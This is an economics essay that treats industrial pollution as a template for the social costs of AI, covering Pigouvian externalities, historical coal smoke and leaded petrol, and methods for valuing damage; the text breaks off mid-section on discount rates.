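# Industrial pollution as a template for the social costs of AI

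## How can a profitable technology leave society worse off?

In economics, an externality is an effect of an activity on people who take no part in it and neither pay nor are paid for it. Externalities can be good or bad, and the bad ones are called external costs. The usual example is air pollution. A factory burns coal to make something its customers want, and the people downwind pay for extra laundry and doctor's visits. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the idea its modern form in 1912, and governments have since acted on it by taxing pollution, limiting it and setting rules about who must compensate whom.

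Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use the same vocabulary. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) assess how well eight harms fit the definition of an externality, including higher electricity prices near data centres, job loss, misinformation and catastrophe. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists possible taxes on data-centre electricity, carbon emissions and the number of calculations a company runs, alongside the pollution taxes that inspired them. Whether the reasoning used for pollution also applies to AI depends on a few ideas, most of them simple.

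### Private, external and social cost

A company deciding whether to use a new machine adds up the cost of wages, fuel, materials and the return its investors expect. That total is the private cost. Any damage the machine does that the company does not pay for is an external cost, and the social cost is the sum of the two. The San Francisco Fed's *What is the difference between private and social costs* (2002) gives the same definitions, with pollution as the example.

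*Anatomy of Market Failure I*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, describes a town where a paper mill and a water-bottling company share a river. The mill can dump its waste in the river for free, and it does so because its rivals are keeping their own costs down. The bottler then has to filter its water more thoroughly, so it bears part of the cost of making paper even though it neither makes paper nor buys it.

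Economists usually focus on the marginal external cost rather than the total. This is the external cost of one more unit of an activity, such as a ton of paper or a mile driven, and it can change as the activity grows. The tenth mill on a river might do far more damage than the first, or hardly any if the first nine have already killed the fish.

### A worked example

Take a product with the demand curve P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units sold. The keenest buyer would pay about 100, and each further unit goes to someone who would pay a dollar less. Each unit costs 20 to make, with an ordinary profit counted in that 20, and enough firms compete that none can charge more. So the price settles at 20, and people buy every unit that is worth at least 20 to them:

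100 − Q = 20, so Q = 80.

The gain to buyers is the gap between what they would have paid and what they did pay. It starts at about 80 on the first unit and shrinks to nothing on the eightieth, which makes an average of 40. Eighty units at 40 each come to 3,200. This is the private surplus. (Firms here only cover their costs, so all of it goes to the buyers.)

Now suppose making each unit also does 30 of damage to people who neither make nor buy the product. The total harm is 80 × 30 = 2,400, so society still gains 800. If the damage is 50 a unit, the total harm is 4,000 and society loses 800. In both cases the price is still 20, the firms still sell 80 units, and no buyer or seller is worse off from the trade.

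| External cost per unit | Private surplus | Total harm | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 0 | +3,200 |
| 30 | 3,200 | 2,400 | +800 |
| 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 50 | 3,200 | 4,000 | −800 |

A profitable technology can leave society worse off because the private surplus is the same in every row. Nobody could tell from the sales figures which row applies.

A net loss of 800 does not make the product worthless. With damage of 50, the social cost is 70 a unit. The first 30 units are worth more than 70 to the people who buy them, and society gains 450 on those. It is the other 50 units that do the damage, with a loss of 1,250. The same split exists when damage is only 30 a unit: society gains 1,250 on the first 50 units and loses 450 on the last 30. So firms can make too much of a product that is good for society overall, and a product that is bad for society overall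 may still be worth making in smaller amounts. (A tax equal to the marginal external cost, which economists call a corrective or Pigouvian tax, is meant to remove just those last units.)

*Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) estimated that air pollution from some American industries does more damage than those industries add in value. The paper multiplied each industry's emissions by the damage that one more unit of them would do, then compared the result with the industry's value added, which is roughly its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Damage was larger than value added in solid waste combustion, sewage treatment, stone quarrying, marinas, and power plants that burn oil or coal. For coal power, the damage estimates run from 0.8 to 5.6 times value added, depending on assumptions about health effects and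 the cost of carbon.

Muller and colleagues warn against concluding that these industries should close. Their result means that the industries pollute more than they would if they had to pay for the damage. Value added also differs from the surplus in the example because it leaves out what customers would have paid above the going price, which is a great deal for electricity.

The arithmetic also rests on a moral assumption, that a dollar lost by a resident matters as much as a dollar gained by a buyer. Pigou did not think this was always safe. The historian of economics Medema (2020) recounts in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?* that Pigou believed a gain in output could reduce welfare overall if it came at the expense of workers and the poor.

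### Why nobody in the sale has a reason to stop

One of Pigou's examples in *Wealth and Welfare* (1912) is the smoke of factory chimneys, which in large towns "inflicts a heavy uncharged loss on the community", one the factory does not pay for. The passage, reprinted in Banzhaf and Walsh's *Smoke from Factory Chimneys* (2024), lists damage to buildings and vegetables, the expense of washing clothes and cleaning rooms, and the extra lamps people had to light.

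Suppose the worked example is set in such a town, with 10,000 residents and damage of 50 a unit. A buyer who values the product at 60 gives up a gain of 40 if she refuses it on principle. If she lives in the town, her share of the damage from her purchase is half a cent. A firm that fits a smoke filter raises its costs above the price of 20, so it loses money on every sale, its customers go to a rival, and the rival's factory produces the same smoke in the town. The residents would like the factory to make less, but they aren't customers, so they have no purchases to withhold.

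Private bargaining can fix some problems that resemble pollution. A tenant farmer who runs down the soil in the last years of a lease harms his landlord, but the two can write a better lease. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou points out that this remedy fails for smoke because the damage falls on "persons other than the contracting parties". The factory and the people downwind have no contract to improve. Pigou therefore argues for letting the state step in, most obviously with taxes on the harmful activity and subsidies for the helpful kind.

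### Losses that work differently

Some losses to outsiders are real but are not waste. In the same market, for example, the price might once have been 40, with buyers taking 60 units, all from firms with old machines that are cheap to run. A new machine then brings the cost, and later the price, down to 20. The old firms get 20 less on each of their 60 units, a total loss of 1,200 that may ruin some of them. But the buyers of those units gain the same 1,200, and other people buy 20 more units and gain a further 200. Economists call an effect that reaches people only through prices a pecuniary externality. In a well-functioning market, it moves money between people without wasting resources.

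Pigou made this argument against people who wanted railway companies to compensate the canals, and against town councils that held back electric lighting to protect their own gasworks. He also considered the best reply, that investors will hesitate to build anything if the next invention can wipe out its earnings. He answered that holding back a new method also slows the inventions that would have come from using it, and he thought this "almost certainly" outweighed the effect on investment.

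Several complaints about AI are, at least on the surface, complaints about prices. Faivre and Cen count rising electricity bills near data centres as a likely externality. If households pay more only because demand has gone up, that is a pecuniary effect, and electricity sellers gain what the households lose. The case for calling it an externality is much stronger if households are paying for power lines that only the data centre needed. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing workers with software is not an externality in itself, and base their argument on the knock-on effects.

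Users can also harm themselves in ways they fail to take into account, as when someone underestimates how hard a habit will be to break. Such a harm is called an internality. The private surplus of 3,200 is correct only if buyers know what they are getting. If they overlook harm to themselves, the true surplus is lower, even before counting the harm to neighbours.

An experiment on social media found signs of both external costs and internalities, which are costs people impose on themselves. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much American college students valued TikTok and Instagram, with real incentives to answer honestly. According to the Brookings Institution's summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), TikTok users would pay $55 on average for four weeks of access, but the same users would pay $24 on average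 to have the platform switched off for four weeks for everyone on their campus, including themselves. When asked why they used a platform they wanted gone, they most often cited the fear of missing out. That fear is an external cost, since each person who joins makes it a little worse to stay off. Some students mentioned addiction, which is closer to an internality.

Measured the standard way, by what each user would pay given that everyone else is there, the platforms make students better off. When Bursztyn and colleagues also count the effect on non-users, the platforms make students worse off. The study covered only students and a four-week offer, so the dollar amounts may not hold for other people or a permanent ban. But the result is direct evidence that people can willingly pay for a product and still prefer that it did not exist.

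### Why breadth of use matters

Economists call steam power, electricity and AI general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who set out the idea in the 1990s, gave such a technology three properties. It spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving, and it helps its users invent other things. Each property can add to an external cost. A technology that spreads widely has many uses. Improvement usually makes each use cheaper, which leads to more use, so total harm can grow even if the harm per use stays the same. The further inventions include uses that nobody considered when first asking whether the technology was safe.

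Suppose that each use of some tool costs outsiders one cent in total, and that people use it a billion times a day. The harm is $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. Spread over 100 million people, it is $36.50 each. Few people would sue over $36.50, and anyone who did would pay for the whole case and share the benefit with everyone else harmed. Users have no more reason to act, since each use does only one cent of harm. In *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, Helbling (2010) says that indirect effects become a problem when they are large. With a technology used this widely, the total can be very large even when no single effect is.

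Lawsuits over pollution were rare in early twentieth-century Pittsburgh, even though everyone could see the harm. Banzhaf and Walsh estimate that the city's air probably held at least ten times as much dust and soot as it does now. When residents did sue the owners of the coke ovens, which baked coal into fuel for the steelworks, courts awarded damages but would not order the ovens to stop because they considered coke too valuable to society. Harms spread thinly across many people are also hard to put a figure on. The economist William Baumol, quoted in Knowledge Problem, accepted corrective taxes in principle, but in 1972 he saw little hope of valuing "effects so widely diffused through the population".

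The definitions used to reason about smoke probably carry over to AI, because they were never only about smoke. Medema shows that for more than three decades after 1920 economists wrote almost nothing about the pollution that had worried Pigou. The word "externality" entered the economics literature only in 1957, in a paper by Francis Bator, and by then the stock example was a beekeeper whose bees feed on a neighbour's apple blossom. In 1954 Tibor Scitovsky had treated smoke and noise as exceptional, because he believed that regulations usually eliminated them. Economists returned to pollution as a practical problem when they began to study the environment and cities.

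A pollution regulator also needs things that are harder to establish than a definition: something to measure, an estimate of the damage each unit does, and someone to charge for it. Faivre and Cen attribute the trouble with AI partly to its wide adoption and to the difficulty of tracing its diffuse effects. They find it hard, for instance, to attribute the harm from misinformation to any particular output or platform. Soot is easier to trace because it comes out of a chimney, but it still took a long time to deal with.

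## What did coal smoke and leaded petrol cost, and why was correction slow?

British coal consumption rose from about 65 million tons a year in the 1850s to 181 million in the decade before the First World War. Industry burned most of it in towns, because factories had to make their own power and be within walking distance of their workers. Two photographs from 1920 show the same view of Sheffield, one on a Sunday morning with the factories idle and the other at noon on Monday with them running. Household fires burned on both days, so the extra smoke on Monday came from industry. Residents could see the smoke, but nobody could have said how much damage it did. Nobody regularly measured the air in the nineteenth century, so economists have had to work out both the smoke and the damage from other records.

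### Separating the jobs from the smoke

Hanlon (2020), in *Coal Smoke, City Growth, and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution*, studied how coal smoke affected the growth of 31 English cities between 1851 and 1911. He estimated each city's coal use by multiplying the number of workers in each industry, taken from the ten-yearly census, by that industry's coal use per worker, taken from a 1907 industrial census. Makers of metal goods, machinery, bricks and pottery used more than 40 tons per worker a year, textile mills about 10, and clothing and tobacco firms less than 2. By this estimate, Sheffield used the most coal per worker and the resort town of Bath the least. Estimates made this way closely matched the county figures that a government commission collected in 1871 (the correlation was 0.912).

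Coal use alone does not show how much harm the smoke did. A new steelworks brings smoke but also jobs, and the wages support shops, builders and landlords. Simply comparing smoky cities with clean ones would mix the two effects, and might well make smoke look good for growth.

Hanlon separates the effect of coal smoke from that of job growth by using differences in how much coal industries burned per worker. A thousand new jobs in metalworking meant over 40,000 more tons of coal burned a year, compared with fewer than 2,000 for a thousand jobs in clothing. Two cities could therefore gain the same number of jobs but very different amounts of smoke, and he compares how their other industries then fared.

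To do this, he takes the mix of industries in a city at the start of a period and supposes that each industry then grew at the rate it grew in all the other cities. That gives a predicted growth in jobs. Weighting the same prediction by coal use per worker gives a predicted growth in coal use. (He avoids the actual figures because a city that is doing well for some other reason will burn more coal as a result.) He then estimates this equation, with all growth in logarithms:

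growth of industry i in city c = b₀ + b₁ × (predicted coal growth) + b₂ × (predicted job growth) + (effect for industry i in that period) + error

The predictions for an industry leave out that industry's own jobs and coal, so b₁ measures how smoke from a city's other industries affects that industry, given the same number of new jobs nearby. This effect is an external cost because it falls on firms that did not burn the coal.

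In cities where industrial coal use grew one standard deviation faster than average (faster than in roughly five cities out of six), employment growth over two decades was 21 to 26 percentage points lower, a loss equal to about half the average growth. The published article and the earlier working paper, Hanlon's *Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution* (2016), give the same range. In the working paper, Hanlon's preferred values for b₁, the coefficient on coal growth, lie between −1.2 and −1.5, and one standard deviation of coal growth is 0.176, so the loss is between 0.176 × 1.2 = 0.21 and 0.176 × 1.5 = 0.26. The estimated effect was too small to distinguish from chance over one decade, and larger over three decades than over two. Hanlon attributes this to the time firms and families take to move.

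The main weakness of the method is that industries that used a lot of coal may have differed from others in some other way that held cities back. Hanlon added controls for firm size, exports, skilled staff, women and young workers, and deaths from violence and accidents, and the result barely changed. He also randomly reassigned the coal figures among the 26 industries a thousand times and reran the estimate each time. Comparing the true estimate with these gave a confidence level of 99 per cent, or 94 per cent with the full set of city controls. This is good evidence for a study of only 31 cities, though some doubt remains.

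He then calculated what would have happened if coal use had grown 10 per cent less over the sixty years, at no extra cost to firms. By 1911 the 31 cities would have had about 1.5 million more residents and 38 per cent of the English population instead of 34. This estimate is less certain than the one for lost employment growth. In the working paper it rests on an estimated effect of coal use on total population of −0.99 with a standard error of 0.63, which is not statistically significant by the usual standards. It also assumes that each city drew its newcomers from the countryside, Ireland and abroad, and none from the other 30 cities. Those 1.5 million people would have lived somewhere in any case, so the figure measures how much smoke limited the cities' growth, not the total loss to the people of Britain.

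### Deaths downwind

The damage to health was more direct. In *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, Beach and Hanlon (2018) used the same method to estimate coal use across England and Wales in the 1850s and compared it with death rates. One objection is that coal towns were also poor and crowded, with dangerous jobs and more infectious disease, any of which could have raised death rates on its own.

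The Economic History Society's *Effects of Coal-Based Air Pollution on Mortality Rates* (2018) compares places just outside the main coal-burning areas that were usually downwind with otherwise similar places that were usually upwind. More people died in the downwind places. Poverty and bad water do not depend on wind direction, so smoke is by far the most likely explanation.

Beach and Hanlon found that an increase of one standard deviation in coal use raised infant mortality by 6 to 8 per cent. About 150 of every 1,000 babies in England and Wales then died before their first birthday, so this means roughly 9 to 12 more deaths per thousand. *The Historical Impact of Coal on Cities*, a survey by Clay, Lewis and Severnini (2023), gives a wider range for the same research, from 1.7 to 10 per cent. Beach and Hanlon also estimate that industrial coal explains about a third of the urban mortality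 penalty, the amount by which death rates in towns exceeded those in the countryside. Historians had mostly blamed the penalty on infection, dirty water and bad food. According to the Economic History Society, the smoke cut life expectancy in Manchester, Sheffield and Birmingham by more than 5 per cent.

### Why one economist called the cost trivial

Nearly forty years before Hanlon's article, Williamson (1981) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Urban Disamenities, Dark Satanic Mills, and the British Standard of Living Debate*, judging the effects of urban squalor on workers "trivial". He reasoned that because nineteenth-century Britons moved around a great deal, workers could avoid towns they disliked. Employers in the worst towns would therefore have had to pay more to attract them, and the extra pay, after allowing for the cost of living, would show how much workers minded the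 conditions.

The extra pay was modest in Williamson's earlier estimates, which Brown's *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living* (1990) gives as 13 per cent for a move to town in the far north, 7 to 10 per cent in the Midlands, Lancashire and Yorkshire, and slightly below zero for a move to London. The historian Sidney Pollard objected to applying this model of the labour market to the period at all. Williamson replied in *Some Myths Die Hard* (1981), pointing to a companion study that applied the same method to 66 urban parishes in 1834. But his later figure for the north was 30 per cent, after he changed the calculation and the definition of the compensation. Brown found that power-loom weavers in 1835 also got substantial extra pay for high rents and poor sanitation in towns, enough to cancel up to a quarter of the gains in living standards that factory workers had made by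 1850.

Hanlon repeated Williamson's analysis and also found a small effect, but he disputes what it measures. Smoke makes a town less pleasant, so workers want more money to live there. It can also make them ill or slow, as later studies have found for pear packers and call-centre staff, so firms offer lower wages and hire fewer people. Suppose workers want 10 per cent more to live in a smoky town, and the smoke makes each of them 8 per cent less productive. Wages there might end up close to wages elsewhere, and an economist who looked only at wages would conclude that the smoke hardly mattered, even though the town had lost many jobs.

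The logic of this reply seems right, and it greatly weakens Williamson's conclusion. The evidence that lower productivity did more damage than unpleasantness is weaker. It comes from wages, rents and prices in 1905 alone, along with assumptions about how firms used labour and coal, and Hanlon calls it tentative. A simpler reason to distrust the wage method is that wages can reflect only the harms workers know about. Parents could see that towns were bad for babies, but a family thinking of leaving the countryside in 1855 could not have known how much the smoke added to the danger.

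### Laws that changed little

Parliament passed acts on smoke in 1866, 1875 and 1891, but they set small fines and covered only "black smoke", so defendants escaped by claiming that theirs was dark brown. Hanlon also blames the political power of mill owners and a general belief that government should leave business alone. In 1952 a fog trapped smoke over London and killed nearly 4,000 people, according to the Economics Observatory, a British economics website. The Clean Air Act followed in 1956, and London took substantial steps against its smoke only in the late 1950s.

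Britain had known for decades that much of the smoke was wasted fuel. In 1871 a committee working on a report on coal commissioned by Parliament described furnace men who threw on coal carelessly and sent a great deal of it up the chimney unburnt. In some districts, it found, the men would "boast of the quantity of coal which they have contrived to burn". The committee also estimated that covering boilers left bare to the wind and rain would save about 30 per cent of the fuel, but few firms made such improvements.

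An external cost explains only part of this. A firm that insulated its boiler would have cut its own fuel bill as well as its neighbours' smoke. But coal was so cheap that the saving was not worth much attention, and the larger gain, cleaner air for the town, went to other people. Firms did pay for taller chimneys, which carried the smoke away from their own workers but spread it more widely, as one would expect of companies that bore only a little of the damage.

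Pittsburgh had a stricter law but seems never to have enforced it. In 1869 the city banned beehive coke ovens, a domed design that let the gas and tar escape. One steel company, Jones and Laughlin, later ran about 1,500 of the ovens in the city, the largest concentration in the world. An ordinance of 1892 required smoke-control devices or taller chimneys. The city tried to impose tougher rules between 1895 and 1907, but state courts ruled that it had exceeded its powers. Banzhaf and Walsh think that frustration with these failures helped prompt the city's attempt in 1913 to put a price on its smoke.

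As a market grew for coal gas, tar and ammonia in the first quarter of the twentieth century, steelmakers replaced beehive ovens with a less polluting design that captured these by-products for sale. Pittsburgh did not pass an effective smoke ordinance until 1941, and war delayed its enforcement until 1946.

### Leaded petrol

Unlike coal smoke, the lead in petrol was invisible, and the companies that sold it paid for nearly all the research on whether it was harmful.

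In 1921 researchers at a General Motors laboratory discovered that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel explodes too early and wastes power. They knew that alcohol also worked, but anyone could make alcohol, whereas General Motors could patent the use of lead. In 1924 the company set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey to sell the additive. That October five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey suffered hallucinations and convulsions and died of lead poisoning, and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol.

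*A "Gift of God"?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes the conference on leaded petrol that the US Surgeon General called in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had warned that spring that lead from exhausts was a bigger problem than the danger to factory workers. He expected it to build up so slowly that almost every car would depend on leaded petrol before the public noticed. Industry representatives replied that opinions were not enough reason to give up such a useful product. A committee of experts then examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, over a few months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might give different results and asked for more publicly funded research.

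The industry, rather than the government, paid for that research. For the next forty years the leading authority on lead was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, who ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati funded by Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company Du Pont. He held that lead occurred naturally in the human body and did no harm below a certain level, and that critics had to prove otherwise. Few people outside the industry had the money or the laboratories to try.

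The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe's view. He needed extremely clean measurements of lead to work out the age of the Earth, and he kept finding contamination everywhere. In 1965 he argued that the typical American carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The level Kehoe called "normal" was common only because everyone had been breathing and eating lead.

Lead also ruins catalytic converters, which American carmakers began fitting in 1975 to meet new exhaust limits, so new cars needed unleaded fuel regardless of concerns about children's health. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued rules to reduce lead in petrol, and a federal court upheld them in 1976 after Ethyl sued. As the amount of lead in petrol fell, the average level in Americans' blood dropped by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. The agency let refiners trade lead allowances during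 the 1980s and cut the permitted amount by about 90 per cent by 1986. A full ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

In *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022), McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total. The average loss was 2.6 points per person, and almost 6 for those born in the late 1960s. They combined blood tests from national health surveys with records of leaded petrol sales to estimate the exposure of children born before the tests began, then applied earlier findings on how much childhood lead lowers IQ. Blood tests do not show where lead came from, so some of the loss is due to old paint and water pipes. The figures for older people also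 depend on petrol sales and blood lead having had the same relationship before the tests began.

### What caused the delay

The gap between the first law or public warning and effective control was long in all three cases.

| Case | First law or warning | Effective control | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal smoke in Britain | 1866 | 1956 | 90 |
| Coal smoke in Pittsburgh | 1869 | 1941 | 72 |
| Leaded petrol in the US | 1925 | 1986 | 61 |

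Correction was slow for different reasons in the two cases. Anyone hoping to act faster on another technology needs to know whether its harm is unmeasured, which calls for research, or well known but unpoliced, which calls for inspectors.

Missing evidence explains much of the delay in regulating lead. Once researchers independent of the industry took up the question, American regulators acted within about a decade. It is a weaker explanation for the delay over smoke, because in 1867 a doctor told a public health association that Manchester's coal smoke caused or worsened bronchitis, and newspapers reported it. Better numbers might have helped, since a figure for deaths is harder to dismiss than a complaint about dirty curtains. But Pittsburgh had banned its coke ovens without any such figure, and it lacked the will to enforce the ban.

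In both cases, profits were concentrated in a few firms, which had good reason to resist change. Ethyl had the advantage of being able to pay for research on lead, which is partly why evidence was scarce. Many of the people who breathed coal smoke also stood to lose from controlling it. Pittsburghers were proud of the "Smoky City" because smoke meant jobs. The Economics Observatory argues that even a government readier to intervene would have struggled to keep the cost of smoke control from falling on the poor. Those who could afford to escape the smoke did so, and in the 1880s Robert Holland complained that the rich could live in the country while the poor had to breathe the stifling air of the city. As a result, the people with the most influence over the law were often those who suffered least from the smoke.

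Each victim lost little, or could not tell what they had lost. No parent can see a loss of 2.6 IQ points, because a child's score can easily vary by more than that from one test to the next. But IQ scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so if a whole population loses 2.6 points, the share of people below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, rises from about 2.3 to 3.4 per cent. In a country of 320 million, that is about 3.5 million more people, none of whom could prove that lead was the reason.

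Enforcement was harder when there were more polluters to watch. American cities began passing smoke laws in the 1880s, but according to Clay and colleagues, the laws achieved little because large firms resisted, bribed inspectors or intimidated them, and there were too many small polluters to control. Every house with a coal fire was a small polluter. Lead reached the air from tens of millions of exhaust pipes, but it was added to petrol at a few hundred refineries, which the government could regulate. This made lead much easier to remove than smoke once the government decided to act.

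Harm that appears late delays correction in a different way, because people have built their lives around the technology by the time anyone can measure the damage. Hanlon detected little loss in cities during the first decade of fast-growing coal use, and far more after two or three decades. Lead does lasting damage to small children. Americans born in the late 1960s were in their fifties when McFarland, Hauer and Reuben published their estimate, and nobody could restore the IQ points they had lost.

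## How is a cost measured when nobody is billed for it?

Economists put a price on pollution by following it in steps from the chimney to the harm it does. They start with an activity, such as burning a ton of coal, and work out the emission (how much soot or sulphur comes out), the exposure (how much of it people breathe, and how many people), the physical effect (extra deaths, dirty shirts, stunted crops) and finally the money value of that effect. Because the steps are multiplied together, their errors can multiply too. If two steps could each be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be wrong by a factor of four.

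Researchers often lack data on one of the middle steps. Hanlon's study of English cities linked coal burned directly to jobs lost, because nobody had measured the air pollution. In Pittsburgh, however, a team of researchers put jars around the city in the early 1910s and weighed the soot in them every month. Banzhaf and Walsh calculate from those records that about 81 tons fell on each square mile in an average month.

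### What smoke added to a laundry bill

The banker and industrialist Richard B. Mellon, who had close ties to coal and metals, paid for this research. The team had nearly thirty members, including nine physicians and surgeons and one economist, John J. O'Connor. His 1913 report, *The Economic Cost of the Smoke Nuisance to Pittsburgh*, is arguably the first systematic estimate of the cost of pollution damage. Experts had already put the yearly loss from smoke at $50 million in Chicago and $6 million in Cleveland, but those figures were guesses, and the experts gave the Pittsburgh team no satisfactory explanation of how they had reached them.

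O'Connor thought smoke obviously made laundry more expensive, but that it was hard to say by how much. He first compared cities. Steam laundries in Pittsburgh spent $5.95 a year per resident, near the top of the range for eleven other cities ($3.67 to $5.98). Pittsburgh also had 342 smoky days between 1907 and 1909, against 9 to 231 in six cities with comparable records. More smoke seemed to go with more washing, but he didn't trust either set of figures enough to base an estimate on them.

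O'Connor then collected laundry costs from 40 men and 20 women who had recently moved to Pittsburgh. One of the 60, a travelling auditor, had kept his bills, which came to $6.50 to $8 a month in Pittsburgh, $4 to $7 in Chicago, and $3 to $5 in Minneapolis or Philadelphia. Others had only their Pittsburgh bills and recalled what they used to pay. The men's bills averaged $3.64 for four weeks, 33 to 50 per cent more than before they moved, so on average each man was paying roughly $12 to $16 a year extra. O'Connor scaled this up to all the men in the city, allowing for those who never used a laundry or sent only their collars, and got an excess of $618,000 a year. The same procedure for women gave $240,000.

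Asking people who had moved was a clever choice because it compares each person with himself, which removes differences in habits between residents of different cities. But the sample was small and the answers relied on memory. A man who moved for a better job might also have started sending more shirts to the laundry even if the air was no dirtier.

Two of O'Connor's other decisions still matter to anyone who estimates an external cost. He compared Pittsburgh with "attainable conditions", meaning the air of an average industrial city such as Cleveland or Detroit, because no steel town would have perfectly clean air. He also looked for a "safe minimum", a figure too cautious for anyone to call exaggerated. He knew that many Pittsburghers avoided laundry bills by wearing dark suits, which earned the city the name "the mourning town", and that his estimate missed this cost. He found signs that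 smoke lowered property values but left them out of his total, perhaps to avoid counting the same loss twice, since a house on a sooty street is cheaper partly because of the extra washing.

He also left out health. He had no doubt that smoke made people ill and that this cost money, but he thought the data were too poor to say how much. A physician and a bacteriologist on the same project found that wards with more soot had more deaths from pneumonia. A Manchester estimate sixteen years later left out health too. According to Dominion's *The Smoke Nuisance* (1929), a city alderman said that Manchester would spend £242,000 a year less on washing clothes if its air were as clean as that of Harrogate, a spa town, and called the damage to health "incalculable".

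The first counts therefore measured what was easy to measure, which turned out to be a small part of the damage. In modern estimates for American coal-fired power plants, deaths make up 94 per cent of the total and damage to materials about 0.1 per cent. Other people can also use a cautious estimate less cautiously. O'Connor's estimate came to about $20 for each resident of one of the smokiest cities in the world, and Liu and Yu describe how it later became the basis for an estimate of $11 billion in damage across the United States.

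### Damage functions, house prices and the value of a life

A damage function estimates how much loss a given amount of a harmful activity causes. For air pollution, the most important part is the link between deaths and fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Researchers estimate this link by following large numbers of people in many cities for years.

Suppose a power plant emits 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, which turns into fine particles and raises their level by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre for a million people downwind. In a normal year 10,000 of those people die. If each extra microgram raises the death rate by 0.6 per cent, the plant raises it by 0.06 per cent, which is six deaths a year, though no doctor could identify which six. If each death is valued at $6 million, the damage is $36 million a year, or $3,600 for each ton of sulphur dioxide.

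The shape of the damage function matters as much as its slope. Robert Kehoe held that lead did no harm below a certain level, which implies a function that stays at zero up to that level and then rises. If he had been right, the lead in an ordinary person's blood would have cost nothing.

Property prices give a more direct estimate of what pollution costs. If two houses differ only in their air and the one in smokier air sells for $10,000 less, buyers will pay $10,000 to avoid the smoke. Later work on Pittsburgh by Banzhaf, Walsh and others found that houses in its dirtiest wards did sell at a discount. Like Williamson's use of wages, this method measures only the harm that people know about. It also can't measure harm that is the same everywhere, because nobody can avoid it by moving.

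The $6 million comes from the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much money people accept to take small risks. If workers want an extra $600 a year to take a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their annual chance of death, then 10,000 such workers together receive $6 million a year, and on average one of them dies from the added risk. In other studies, researchers ask people directly what they would pay for a little more safety. The figure is a price for risk spread over many people and isn't meant as the price of a particular person's life. It depends on income, because people short of money accept risks for less.

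### Industries that do more damage than they add in value

Muller and colleagues ran the whole chain for the American economy in 2002. Their computer model first calculated the total damage from the country's air pollution. Then it added one ton of one pollutant in one place and calculated the total again, and the increase was the marginal external cost of that ton. They repeated this for six pollutants at each of 10,000 sources, which gave them 60,000 separate prices. At these prices, the year's emissions did $184 billion of damage. (If the last ton does more harm than the first, pricing every ton like the last one overstates the total, but national accounts value goods in the same way.)

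Coal-fired power plants did $53 billion of the damage, or 2.8 cents for each kilowatt-hour they generated. Households paid an average of 8.4 cents per kilowatt-hour at the time. For the seven industries whose damage clearly exceeded their value added, the table gives the damage, its ratio to value added, and that ratio under two other assumptions.

| Industry | Damage ($ billion a year) | Damage ÷ value added | With a life at $2 million | With the same value at every age |
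|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid waste combustion | 4.9 | 6.72 | 2.31 | 16.75 |
| Oil-fired power | 1.8 | 5.13 | 1.77 | 13.06 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | 4.69 | 1.64 | 12.09 |
| Coal-fired power | 53.4 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 5.63 |
| Stone quarrying | 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.76 | 4.47 |
| Marinas | 2.2 | 1.51 | 0.53 | 3.84 |
| Other petroleum and coal products | 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.48 | 3.34 |

The main estimate values an average worker's life at $6 million and an older person's at less, because older people have fewer years left. Most of the people killed by air pollution are old, so counting every death equally raises the ratios of damage to value added about two and a half times. Valuing a life at $2 million cuts the ratios by about two-thirds, and four of the seven industries then cause less damage than the value they add. Using a different study's estimate of how deadly fine particles are would more than double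 the ratio for coal, to 4.83.

The industries' ranking hardly changes under any of these assumptions, so the study is much better evidence about which industries do the most harm for their size than about whether a given industry's ratio is above or below 1. Some ratios are also too high because value added understates what an industry's output is worth. A sewage plant's value added, for example, depends on the fees it charges, which may be far less than clean water is worth to a city.

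*Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* later applied this kind of accounting to a longer period. It estimates that air pollution damage fell from roughly 30 per cent of output after the Second World War to under 10 per cent in 2016. Output grew faster than output minus pollution damage before the Clean Air Act of 1970, and more slowly afterwards. The ordinary growth figures therefore overstated economic progress in the first period and understated it in the second.

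### Carbon dioxide and the price of the future

Soot and sulphur do most of their damage within a few hundred miles and a few years. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet for centuries, so an estimate of its damage has to include harm in every country and to people not yet born. The social cost of carbon is the value today of all the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide will do.

Muller and colleagues valued the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $7.40. This added $15 billion to the damage from coal-fired power and raised the ratio of damage to value added from 2.2 to 2.8. The Biden administration later used $190 per ton, which is more than fifteen times as much even after inflation, though part of the increase is because a ton emitted later does more harm. At the higher value, the carbon dioxide from those coal plants would have done at least four times as much damage as everything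 else from their chimneys.

Much of the disagreement comes from the discount rate, the percentage by which economists shrink a future loss for each year of delay. A loss of D dollars in t years, at a discount rate of r, is worth this much today:

D ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

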